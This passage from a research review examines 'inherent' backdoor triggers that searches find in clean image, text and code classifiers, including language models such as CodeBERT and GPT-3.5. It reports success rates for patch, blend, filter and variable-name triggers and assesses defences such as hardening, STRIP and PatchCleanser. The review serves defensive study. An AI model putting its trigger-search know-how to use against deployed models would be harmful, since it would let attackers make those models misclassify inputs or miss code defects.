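A blend of thousands of words may fool a model when no single word does. The temperature T controls how much the words blend. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1, but the first word's probability rises to 99% at T = 0.2. DBS (dynamic bound-scaling) lowers the temperature during the search and raises it if the search gets stuck. PICCOLO also uses a differentiable representation of words, and Reese and colleagues count it among the successful methods of the TrojAI programme.

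### Image models

Tao and colleagues searched 40 image models, 20 trained on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. They picked the models at random from public collections, covering 34 network designs. They tried five or six target classes per model for universal triggers and three to five pairs of classes for label-specific triggers.

A search of VGG16, an ImageNet model, found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The patch covers 0.9% of the picture, a fifth of the area of the injected patch used for comparison. In another model, DenseNet-161, a dynamic trigger covering 6% of the picture made the model classify every cat as a bird.

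The next table covers universal triggers in the 20 CIFAR-10 models. The averages come from Tao and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from their results for each model.

| Class | Attack | Average ASR | Range across models | Models with ASR of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Patch | 88.31% | 76–96% | 17 |
| I | Dynamic | 83.58% | 59–98% | 13 |
| I | Input-aware | 57.73% | 37–82% | 1 |
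| I | Composite | 99.95% | 99.9–100% | 20 |
| II | WaNet | 31.50% | 19–46% | 0 |
| II | Invisible | 95.53% | 73–99.6% | 19 |
| III | Blend | 86.39% | 61–99.9% | 14 |
| III | Reflection | 79.72% | 60–92% | 11 |
| III | SIG | 68.65% | 39–86% | 3 |
| IV | Filter | 67.99% | 30–94% | 3 |
| IV | DFST | 89.78% | 74–98% | 17 |

Tao and colleagues label these figures as maximum ASRs, apparently the best result for each model among the target classes they tried. An attacker who needs one particular class may do worse.

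The class of an attack is a poor guide to its ASR. Class II contains both the weakest attack and the second strongest, 64 points apart, whereas the averages of the four classes differ by at most 19 points. Tao and colleagues conclude that clean models have no WaNet-type backdoors, because the twisted lines WaNet produces don't occur in the real world. The size limits may also have contributed to the gap. WaNet's limit was an L2 of 6.22 and the invisible attack's was 15.39, so the search for warps was restricted to much smaller changes. Running both searches with the same limit would show how much of the gap comes from the kind of change.

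On ImageNet, almost all the universal patches had an ASR above 80%, while label-specific patches generally did worse. This is surprising because universal triggers have to work on more classes. Tao and colleagues suggest that a universal trigger imitates features the model associates with the target class, whereas a label-specific trigger exploits whatever separates two particular classes, which some models learn more reliably. For some ImageNet models, the search produced no universal Class IV trigger.

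Tao and colleagues report a total of 315 inherent backdoors in 54 models, nearly six per model. This total would depend heavily on the minimum ASR required to count a backdoor. Of the 220 attack-model combinations behind the table, 185 have an ASR of at least 50%, but only 118 reach 80%.

In the preprint, Tao and colleagues report the same total of 315 backdoors, but in 56 models, each with at least one. Leaving out the two program-analysis models should have lowered the total by at least two, unless they found other backdoors in the meantime.

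### Text models

The other 14 models classify text. Five were trained on IMDb film reviews, five on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and four on AG News articles. Tao and colleagues used 40 reviews or 80 articles for each search and report that every model had a trigger of at most ten words with an ASR above 80%.

One word gave an ASR of 84.78% on an IMDb model. Four words gave more than 94% on three of the Rotten Tomatoes models, and two to six words gave more than 90% on the news models. In one example, the word "tomatoes" made a model classify favourable reviews as unfavourable. The model may have learned from the name of the review site to associate the word with bad films.

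All these triggers consist of inserted words. Tao and colleagues left invisible characters, synonyms, templates and writing styles to future work, so their search covers only one of the groups in the text half of the table. Unlike in TrojanLM, the inserted words didn't have to form a fluent sentence. The results therefore show that clean text models are vulnerable to odd words, but not whether they are vulnerable to paraphrases.

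### Existing scanners on the same models

Tao and colleagues also ran three scanners for injected backdoors on the downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24 inherent backdoors with a high ASR, ABS found 53, and Pixel, an improved trigger search from the same research group, found 65. All of them were patch backdoors.

The gap between 65 and 315 mostly reflects what each tool looks for. Tao and colleagues don't report how many of the 315 were patches, so these totals can't be used to compare the quality of the searches. The comparison does show that a clean result from a patch scanner is weak evidence about the other classes of trigger.

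Sun and colleagues' method for recovering triggers from poisoned models had an attack success rate of only about 2% on a clean ImageNet model, and they had already written that it doesn't break clean classifiers. When a search finds no trigger, then, the model may be sound or the search may be unsuitable, and the same caution applies to WaNet.

### Where the weaknesses come from

Tao and colleagues think the training data is the main cause of these weaknesses. If so, models trained on the same data should share them even when their designs differ. To test this, they searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once and tried them on five others. Most had an ASR above 70%. The universal Class IV trigger was weaker on three of the models but still moved about half the test images to the target class.

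They also trained three models, each on a random 80% of the data, and searched each one for a patch. All three patches consisted mainly of blue pixels. Each patch had an ASR between 91.8% and 95.2% on the model it was found on, and between 80.9% and 96.3% on the other two. But two random subsets of this size share on average 64% of the full dataset, so we should expect the models to have similar weaknesses. Splitting the data into parts with no shared images would have been a harder test.

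How well a trigger works also depends on the network's design. Triggers built from two models of one family, such as ResNet, usually worked better on that family than on others. Tao and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of tiles. A trigger from the transformer had an ASR of 80.4% on the transformer and 72.4% on ResNet-50, while triggers from ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. The transformer's trigger showed features of the target class, but the one from ResNet-50 looked like random pixels. A trigger that resembles a cat probably has a better chance of working on any network that recognises cats.

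Finally, they retrained one model with different settings and tried the old triggers on it. Training with smaller batches lowered the ASR by about 20 points, though it stayed around 50% or higher. The number of passes through the data and the learning rate had little effect. This experiment tested only old triggers, and a model that resists them may have new weaknesses that only a fresh search would find.

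None of these experiments changed the contents of the dataset. The weaknesses persist when the model design and training settings change, so the data is probably important, but the experiments don't identify which images are responsible.

### Variable names as triggers

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched for triggers in models that process program code. Their triggers are variable or function names, so inserting one doesn't change what the program does. Restricting triggers to such names preserves the meaning of the input better than any limit on the number of changed words.

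The study used the Greedy Coordinate Gradient algorithm to search for the names. The algorithm uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then tests them individually, so it never feeds the model a blend of words. The study covers 44 combinations of model, task and target. The tasks were detecting defects, finding code that matches a query, summarising code and repairing it.

| Model | ASR for defect detection, two target labels | ASR for summaries | ASR for repairs |
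|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18.1%, 57.2% | 1.3–9.9% | 2.2–9.1% |
| CodeT5 | 2.8%, 9.9% | 7.1–22.4% | 1.2–6.0% |
| UniXcoder | 62.3%, 73.8% | 1.0–5.2% | 1.2–3.9% |
| StarCoder | – | 2.6–7.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder | – | 4.3–10.4% | – |

The ASR was below 10% in 30 of the 38 combinations for which Chen and colleagues report one, and above 50% in only three. They call natural backdoors prevalent in these models, which is hard to accept under the definition used so far, since it requires a backdoor's trigger to work on most inputs. Triggers that they planted by poisoning had an ASR close to 100% on all three defect detectors. The ASR may have been low for summaries and repairs because the trigger has to make the model write one particular wrong word, such as "close" instead of "open", whereas a defect detector only chooses between two labels.

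UniXcoder's average of 68% on defect detection is still worrying, because it means that renaming a variable could often stop the model from detecting a flaw. The study tested small or old models. StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder had about one billion parameters, and the largest system was GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues couldn't inspect GPT-3.5's weights, so they trained a small model to imitate its summaries and searched that model for triggers instead. One of the resulting triggers had an ASR of 12% on GPT-3.5 itself, and two others failed.

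This study investigates causes further than the one on images. Chen and colleagues computed how strongly each token in the training data is associated with the target, and counted a token as biased if its association was more than three standard deviations above the average. Every trigger they examined for code search and summaries contained at least one biased token. In one experiment, the variable name "align_FN_loads_sam_filename" moved code up the search results to an average position 31% of the way down the list. When they removed the biased token, "filename", the average position was 41%. Removing other tokens usually made little difference.

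Together, five of the most biased tokens worked only slightly better than random tokens, so the search must be adding something that word counts miss. Removing a token from a trigger shows whether the trained model relies on it, but not how that reliance arose. To test whether the training data is the cause, one could rebalance the token across the training set, retrain the model and search again.

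### Clean models in TrojAI

The organisers of TrojAI saw triggers in untampered models mainly as a source of false alarms. Reese and colleagues looked for untampered models that at least half of the competing teams had judged poisoned. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the untampered models met this condition. In the other three rounds, only one or two models did.

A wrong verdict doesn't prove that a model contains a working trigger. The misjudged models tended to have had more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small hostile changes. In some rounds, many of them also shared a training dataset. These patterns did not appear in every round. Reese and colleagues treat the models as possible cases of natural vulnerability and do not settle on a cause.

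They therefore tested clean and poisoned traffic sign models directly by optimising patches against them, placing some on the sign and others in the top right corner of the picture. The small patches on the sign, which covered 5% to 15% of it, resembled the coloured polygons the organisers had planted as triggers.

Clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable, except that the search sometimes rediscovered the trigger planted in a poisoned model. In poisoned models, some of the small patches with an ASR above 80% looked like the original polygon. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities are real but weaker than planted triggers, which almost always worked, and that the natural vulnerabilities did not distort the competition's results.

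This seems to contradict Tao and colleagues, who describe inherent backdoors as equally dangerous. Much of the difference comes from patch size. In the corner of the 256-by-256 picture, a patch of 48 by 48 pixels had a consistently high ASR, while one of 16 by 16 pixels typically had less than 20%. The smaller patch covers 0.4% of the picture and the larger one 3.5%, which is still within Tao and colleagues' limit of 6%. Reese and colleagues based their conclusion on patches that matched the planted polygons.

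The content of the patch also mattered, since black squares and random noise in the corner had no effect at any size. A black patch on the sign itself sometimes worked, perhaps because it covered part of the symbol.

Reese and colleagues also consider triggers that aren't drawn on the image. A model that classifies satellite images may learn to associate football pitches with schools, so an army could disguise a base by building a pitch on it. Reese and colleagues tested a model on real satellite images and found that its error rate on military facilities differed significantly between pictures taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and those taken at other times. They chose this window from many because it showed the largest difference, which exaggerates the significance of the result. A higher error rate also doesn't mean that the errors all go to one class, as they would with a backdoor.

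### Universal perturbations and the word "backdoor"

Researchers knew before this work that adding one fixed pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), to every image could make a clean model misclassify most of them. Tao and colleagues write that a UAP differs from their triggers because it has no particular target class, changes only the input itself, and has an L-infinity limit.

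The difference is large for filters and for triggers that vary with the image, but small for Class III. A blend fades every image and adds the same faint pattern, α × δ. Apart from the fading, an inherent blend backdoor is a UAP with a target class. Adding a target isn't new either, since Tao and colleagues cite earlier work on targeted universal perturbations. Their contribution is the wider range of templates and distances.

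Chen and colleagues instead distinguish the two by origin. They describe a UAP as an artificial pattern, and a natural backdoor as the result of features that the model learned from its training data. This fits the trigger "filename", which appears in 3.7% of the Python programs in their dataset. It fits "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" less well. That name made CodeBERT classify a defective program as free of defects, but its last word doesn't occur in the training corpus, and an optimiser produced the combination, just as it produces a UAP. Origin is also hard to use as a test, because the search finds a trigger without showing how the model came to respond to it.

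Where they can, Reese and colleagues write of natural vulnerabilities rather than "natural trojans", because "trojan" implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model. The maker of a planted backdoor also has the advantage of knowing the trigger from the start, whereas an inherent backdoor's trigger has to be searched for, which anyone with the weights and a hundred pictures can do.

Planted and natural triggers also have different effects inside the model. In CodeBERT, Chen and colleagues found that planted triggers moved the representations of programs into separate clusters in the deeper layers, with an average shift of 7.8 in the last layer. Natural triggers shifted them by only 2.8 and left them mixed with the representations of clean programs.

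Tao and colleagues' argument that both kinds are equally exploitable is most convincing for triggers such as the small patch in VGG16, which has no obvious connection to the class it produces and works on nearly every image. The argument is weaker for triggers that contain real evidence for the target class. One of Tao and colleagues' text triggers, "compelling refreshing refreshing", makes a model call an unfavourable review favourable. The model gives these words too much weight, but they are words of praise and might make a human reader hesitate too.

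Tao and colleagues checked the size of each trigger but did not ask people to classify the altered inputs. Some of the 315 triggers may therefore have changed the correct answer as well as the model's answer. This is most likely for the composite triggers.

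## Whether a defence against one attack covers the rest of its class

Tao and colleagues hoped that a defender could repair a model once for each class of trigger instead of once for each attack. They tested this on Classes I and IV with model hardening, which retrains a model on triggers until the triggers stop working.

### Hardening on patches and on filters

They adapted MOTH (model orthogonalization), a hardening method that some of them had published in 2022. *DECK* describes its aim as increasing the distance between classes, where two classes are far apart if only a large trigger can turn one into the other. MOTH repeats three steps:

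1. For two classes, such as cats and dogs, use Neural Cleanse to find a small trigger that makes the model classify cats as dogs, and another that makes it classify dogs as cats.
2. Stamp each trigger on pictures of the class it fools, and train the model on them.
3. Choose the next pair of classes, preferring the one whose distance is increasing most.

*BELT* (2023), a paper on attacks that evade defences, explains that the stamped pictures keep their correct labels. A cat with a trigger on it is still labelled "cat", so the model has to ignore the trigger and rely on the cat. Selecting only some pairs of classes saves a lot of work, because ten classes form 45 pairs and 1,000 classes form 499,500.

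Tao and colleagues kept this procedure but replaced Neural Cleanse with their own searches. They hardened a model once on Class I patches and once on Class IV triggers. They then searched the hardened models for six kinds of trigger, which is a harder test than retrying the old triggers.

| Result | Original model | Hardened on patches | Hardened on Class IV triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of patch (Class I) | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
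| ASR of dynamic (Class I) | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| ASR of input-aware (Class I) | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| ASR of composite (Class I) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR of filter (Class IV) | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0% |
| ASR of DFST (Class IV) | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |
| Clean accuracy | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |

Hardening on patches also worked against dynamic triggers, whose ASR fell to about what guessing among ten classes would give. It helped much less against Class IV, where the filter lost 12 points and DFST 17. Hardening on Class IV triggers stopped the filter and more than halved the ASR of DFST, but patches still fooled the model on 82% of pictures. The cost in accuracy was 2.03 points for patches and 1.05 for Class IV triggers. (Tao and colleagues give it as less than 2%.)

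This is the best evidence that the classes are useful for defence, but most of the support for Class I comes from the dynamic attack. The input-aware trigger had an ASR of only 21% before hardening, so there was little to remove. A dynamic trigger is a patch that changes its place and pattern, so it isn't very surprising that a model trained to ignore many patches ignores this one too.

The results also appear to come from a single model, since the original patch ASR of 94.99% is identical to that of a ResNet-18 in the search of CIFAR-10 models. That network's filter ASR was 84.08% in the search but is 47.56% here, probably because the earlier figure was the best among several target classes. If so, changing the target class can alter the filter's ASR by 37 points, three times as much as hardening on patches did. The small differences in the table therefore carry little weight.

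It is also unclear whether the Class IV triggers used for hardening were filters, DFST-like changes or both. If they included filters, the fall to 0% only shows that the model learned to resist triggers it had trained on.

Tao and colleagues didn't test Classes II and III. A test on blends would have been especially informative, because a blend uses the same stamping formula as a patch but changes nearly every pixel. If hardening on patches also stopped blends, the shared formula would explain the success against dynamic triggers better than L0 would. If blends still worked, the choice of distance would look more important.

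*DECK* gives some support for separate treatment. It reports that its hardening method, built for triggers that alter the whole picture, increased the distance between classes more than MOTH did.

### Why composite triggers survived

The composite attack's success rate stayed at 100%, although the attack belongs to the class of attacks used for hardening. Tao and colleagues explain that hardening removes low-level features the model has overfitted to, such as small colour patterns that are common by chance in one class of images. A composite trigger mixes two ordinary pictures, so it may not rely on such features.

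This is plausible, but any trigger that covers half of the picture has a simpler problem. Suppose the left half shows an automobile and the right half an airplane. The picture is both an airplane with its left half replaced and an automobile with its right half replaced. Hardening the model against triggers in both directions would require it to label the same picture "airplane" and "automobile".

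Retraining cannot satisfy both requirements. Tao and colleagues call for new techniques against composite triggers, but a better defence wouldn't settle which answer is correct. Lowering the size limit for Class I from 50% to the 6% used for patches would exclude the composite attack. All the attacks that would remain in the class responded to hardening on patches, though only in this one experiment.

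MOTH can also miss a trigger small enough for Class I. It failed against the backdoors of Ma and colleagues, which need both a trigger and an unrelated feature, such as a smile. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to MOTH's search, which looks for a trigger that works on a whole class and so may not find a meaningful one. If the search fails, MOTH has nothing useful to train on.

Even where hardening works, it may not remove the vulnerability completely. A patch ASR of 26.93% means one trigger still fools the model on about a quarter of the pictures. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that completely removing a planted backdoor without damaging normal performance is an unsolved problem.

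### Detecting triggered pictures

Other defences leave the model alone and try to recognise triggered pictures when they arrive. STRIP overlays the incoming picture on many clean ones and classifies each mixture. It then computes the Shannon entropy of the predictions,

−Σ p × ln p

where p is the probability of each class. The entropy is zero if the model is certain, and about 6.9 if it spreads its confidence evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. STRIP assumes that a planted trigger still forces the target class when another picture covers it, so that low entropy indicates a trigger.

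Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on 20 clean ImageNet models, with 1,000 clean pictures and 1,000 triggered copies. They set the threshold to reject 1% of clean pictures, and counted a model as protected if fewer than 20% of triggered pictures got through. STRIP protected four models from universal Class I triggers according to the conference paper, and three according to the preprint. It protected one model from label-specific Class I triggers and none from Class IV triggers.

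They explain that inherent triggers use features the model learned from normal pictures. Mixing in another picture weakens these features just as it weakens those of a clean picture, so the entropy looks normal. This explanation depends on where the trigger came from, not on its class.

Activation Clustering had the same difficulty. It takes the pictures a model gives the same label, divides their activations in the last hidden layer into two clusters, and treats a clear split as a sign that one cluster contains triggered pictures. For both Class I and Class IV, the method could not distinguish sets with triggered pictures from clean sets, and many clean sets split more clearly than the triggered ones.

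### Certificates for patches and faint patterns

PatchCleanser is designed to prove that a patch cannot change the model's answer. It covers one part of the picture with a black mask, classifies the result, and repeats this for every mask position. If the predictions disagree, it adds a second mask and classifies the picture again. The proof holds only if the masks can cover the whole trigger and the model still classifies clean pictures correctly with two masks on them.

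PatchCleanser certified only 0.20% of images with inherent Class I patches, and none with dynamic, Class II or Class IV triggers. Tao and colleagues explain that inherent triggers can spread over a large area. A mask big enough to cover such a trigger would also hide much of the object. L0 counts changed pixels regardless of where they lie, so PatchCleanser may be able to cover one Class I trigger but not another with the same number of changed pixels.

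Another certificate covers universal perturbations with an L-infinity limit. Its certified accuracy was 66% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, but fell to 0% on both when Tao and colleagues added Class I triggers. The drop fits the classification, since a patch can change a pixel by any amount. Tao and colleagues don't report the same test on Class III triggers, which would show whether a certificate for one distance covers the attacks grouped under that distance.

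### Pruning and adversarial training

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images and then retrains the model on a small clean dataset. It is based on the assumption that a planted backdoor uses neurons that are idle on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10 models, fine-pruning had no effect on inherent Class I triggers and only slightly reduced the attack success rate of Class IV triggers, apart from a larger drop in one VGG19 model. Two other repair methods, ANP and NAD, had similar results.

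We would expect this if an inherent trigger relies on neurons that are also used to recognise ordinary pictures. Pruning those neurons would reduce clean accuracy, and Tao and colleagues required the drop to stay below 2%.

Adversarial training prepares a model only for hostile changes up to a limit ε. Tao and colleagues downloaded five adversarially trained ResNet-50 models, each trained with a different L2 limit on pixel changes.

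For small values of ε, the search found patches with an ASR above 70%. At ε = 5, it needed a patch larger than the size limit, but clean accuracy had fallen to 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normal model. Class IV triggers did worse at ε = 1, with an ASR of 20%, where clean accuracy was 70.43%, but at ε = 3 the search found one with an ASR of 60%.

More adversarial training therefore didn't steadily reduce the models' weakness to Class IV triggers. Limits on pixel L2 correspond most closely to Class II, which Tao and colleagues didn't report testing on these models. Their results show that protection in one space carries over poorly to others, but they don't show how well it works in its own space.

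### Traces inside the model

The hardening and certification methods depend on how the trigger changes the picture, whereas Activation Clustering and Fine-pruning look for traces inside the model. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* investigates whether one predicts the other. It compares ten planted attacks on four image datasets, mostly using ResNet-18 models, and measures their traces, or footprints, in three spaces:

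- Input measures compare the clean and triggered pictures. They include L1, L2, L-infinity, SSIM and LPIPS.
- Feature measures test how easily the backdoored model's own features separate triggered pictures from clean ones. One is the silhouette score, which is high when the two form distinct clusters.
- Parameter measures look for channels, each the output of one kernel, that have an unusually strong influence on later layers or react strongly to the trigger. Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures the reaction.

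The feature space here differs from the one in Class IV, where Tao and colleagues use a separate encoder to judge how much a picture has changed. The feature measures here describe how the victim model responds. The study therefore tests whether a trigger's size predicts the model's internal response, and it does not evaluate the choice of encoder in Class IV.

The study ranked 76 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate by each measure, then compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Within each dataset, the average correlation was 0.69 among input measures, 0.61 among feature measures and 0.50 among parameter measures. Between spaces, it was −0.09 for input and feature measures, −0.28 for input and parameter measures, and 0.42 for feature and parameter measures.

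A small change to the image therefore doesn't predict a small change inside the model. The negative correlation with the parameter measures suggests a trade-off, but −0.28 is weak. The correlation may also reflect the choice of attacks, since some of their designers tried to reduce only one kind of change.

BppAttack, which reduces the precision of colours, had the smallest footprint in the input space. Adap-Patch, a patch attack designed to make triggered and clean features overlap, had the smallest in the feature space, and Grond, designed to leave few traces in the parameters, had the smallest in the parameter space. The same three attacks had the smallest footprints after attacks with an ASR below 60% were excluded, which suggests that the results were not just due to failed backdoors. With a limit of 80%, the feature-space and parameter-space results each depended on a single successful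 model.

The CIFAR-10 results can also be compared with the four classes of image attack. The table gives results with 0.3% of the data poisoned, except for WaNet, which used 2%, and DFBA, which edits the weights directly. The classes of Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend and DFBA are inferred from their triggers, since Tao and colleagues didn't classify them.

| Attack | Class | ASR | L2 | Silhouette score | TAC |
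|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | I | 100% | 2.84 | 0.36 | 8.0 |
| Adap-Patch | I | 92.2% | 6.77 | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| DFBA | I | 100% | 2.99 | – | 413 |
| WaNet | II | 95.3% | 1.42 | 0.38 | 14.3 |
| Blend | III | 94.8% | 4.92 | 0.28 | 4.3 |
| Adap-Blend | III | 87.9% | 4.97 | 0.15 | 4.6 |
| DFST | IV | 100% | 10.8 | 0.34 | 11.8 |

BadNets and DFBA are in the same class and their triggers are about the same size, but the reaction inside the DFBA model is about 50 times as strong because the attack passes through a single channel in each layer. A defence that looks for such a channel could find DFBA easily and miss BadNets. Adap-Patch is also in this class, but its triggered pictures hardly separate from clean ones. The silhouette score for BadNets is closer to the scores for WaNet and DFST, which belong to two other classes, than to the score for Adap-Patch.

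WaNet has the smallest L2 in the table and the largest TAC apart from DFBA's. Its largest pixel change is 0.173, slightly smaller than the blend's 0.191. A model hardened against every change of up to 0.2 per pixel might therefore resist WaNet's warp as well as the blend, although the two attacks belong to different classes.

The study also compared the footprints with the results of ten defences, after adjusting for the dataset and the original attack success rate. Input measures were most closely associated with the results of defences that reconstruct triggers, feature measures with those of defences that detect triggered samples, and parameter measures with those of defences that prune or repair the model. No measure predicted the results of all ten defences.

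Tao and colleagues' classes describe the change to the input, so they are more likely to help with defences that reconstruct triggers than with the other two kinds. The comparison is rough because the attackers had different levels of access and the parameter measures work only for convolutional networks.

### One search template for each kind of trigger

Some recent detectors handle several kinds of trigger. UNICORN learns the space in which to search for a trigger, whereas *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate search template for each kind. The defender in *DeBackdoor* can run the model on a few clean images but can't see its weights.

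Without the weights, the defender has no gradients to follow. The ASR is also a poor guide, because a slightly better trigger often changes no predictions at all. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smooth version, the average over all pictures of

1 / (1 + exp(−λ × δ))

Here δ is the model's confidence in the target class minus its highest confidence in any other class, and λ sets how sharply the score changes near zero. With λ = 10, raising δ from −0.10 to −0.05 increases the score from 0.27 to 0.38, although the prediction is still correct. The search changes the trigger at random and keeps changes that improve it. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make it worse, so it doesn't get stuck.

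For patches, the template is a location, a size and a pattern. For blends, it is a pattern and its strength at each pixel, and for WaNet it is the grid of random shifts. Popovic and colleagues also tested LIRA, which trains a network to add faint noise to each picture. They found LIRA backdoors by searching for a fixed blend with a tighter limit. This worked because the poisoned models had also learned to respond to fixed noise.

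These templates only partly match the classes. LIRA resembles the invisible attack in Class II, but a search for Class III blends detects it. WaNet is also in Class II but needs its own template. Which template works depends on the operation that creates the change, and an attack's class doesn't specify that operation.

Popovic and colleagues report detection as AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. It was 1.00 for blends, WaNet and LIRA on every dataset tested, and for patches on all but one. The average scores, which closely approximate the ASR, show how wide the gaps were across three datasets:

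| Attack | Clean models | Backdoor with one target class | Backdoor with a different target for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 28.8–48.1% | 99.8–99.9% | 97.8–99.7% |
| LIRA | 10.2–16.0% | 75.0–98.6% | 59.3–97.5% |

A defender with a single model needs a threshold, which a perfect AUROC doesn't provide. Popovic and colleagues use a threshold of 95% for WaNet, but the average LIRA model with one target class scores below that on two of the three datasets. A lower threshold would separate the averages in this table, but for other templates it could produce false alarms, because clean models can have strong triggers too.

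This happened with patches on MNIST, where the AUROC fell to 0.9. Some patches were 10 by 10 pixels, or 13% of the picture, which is enough to turn one digit into another. For clean models, the search usually put its patch in the middle of the picture, where the digit is. When the search returned the wrong target class for a backdoored model, that class was always 8, since a few extra strokes turn many digits into an 8. As with composite triggers, a high ASR is no longer evidence of a backdoor if the size limit lets a trigger change what the picture shows.

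All these tests used image models, and Tao and colleagues' table includes no similar hardening experiment for text models. Reese and colleagues found that a detection technique that works for images often fails for language. The general approach could stay much the same, but the TrojAI teams had to do significant work to adapt it to each new domain.
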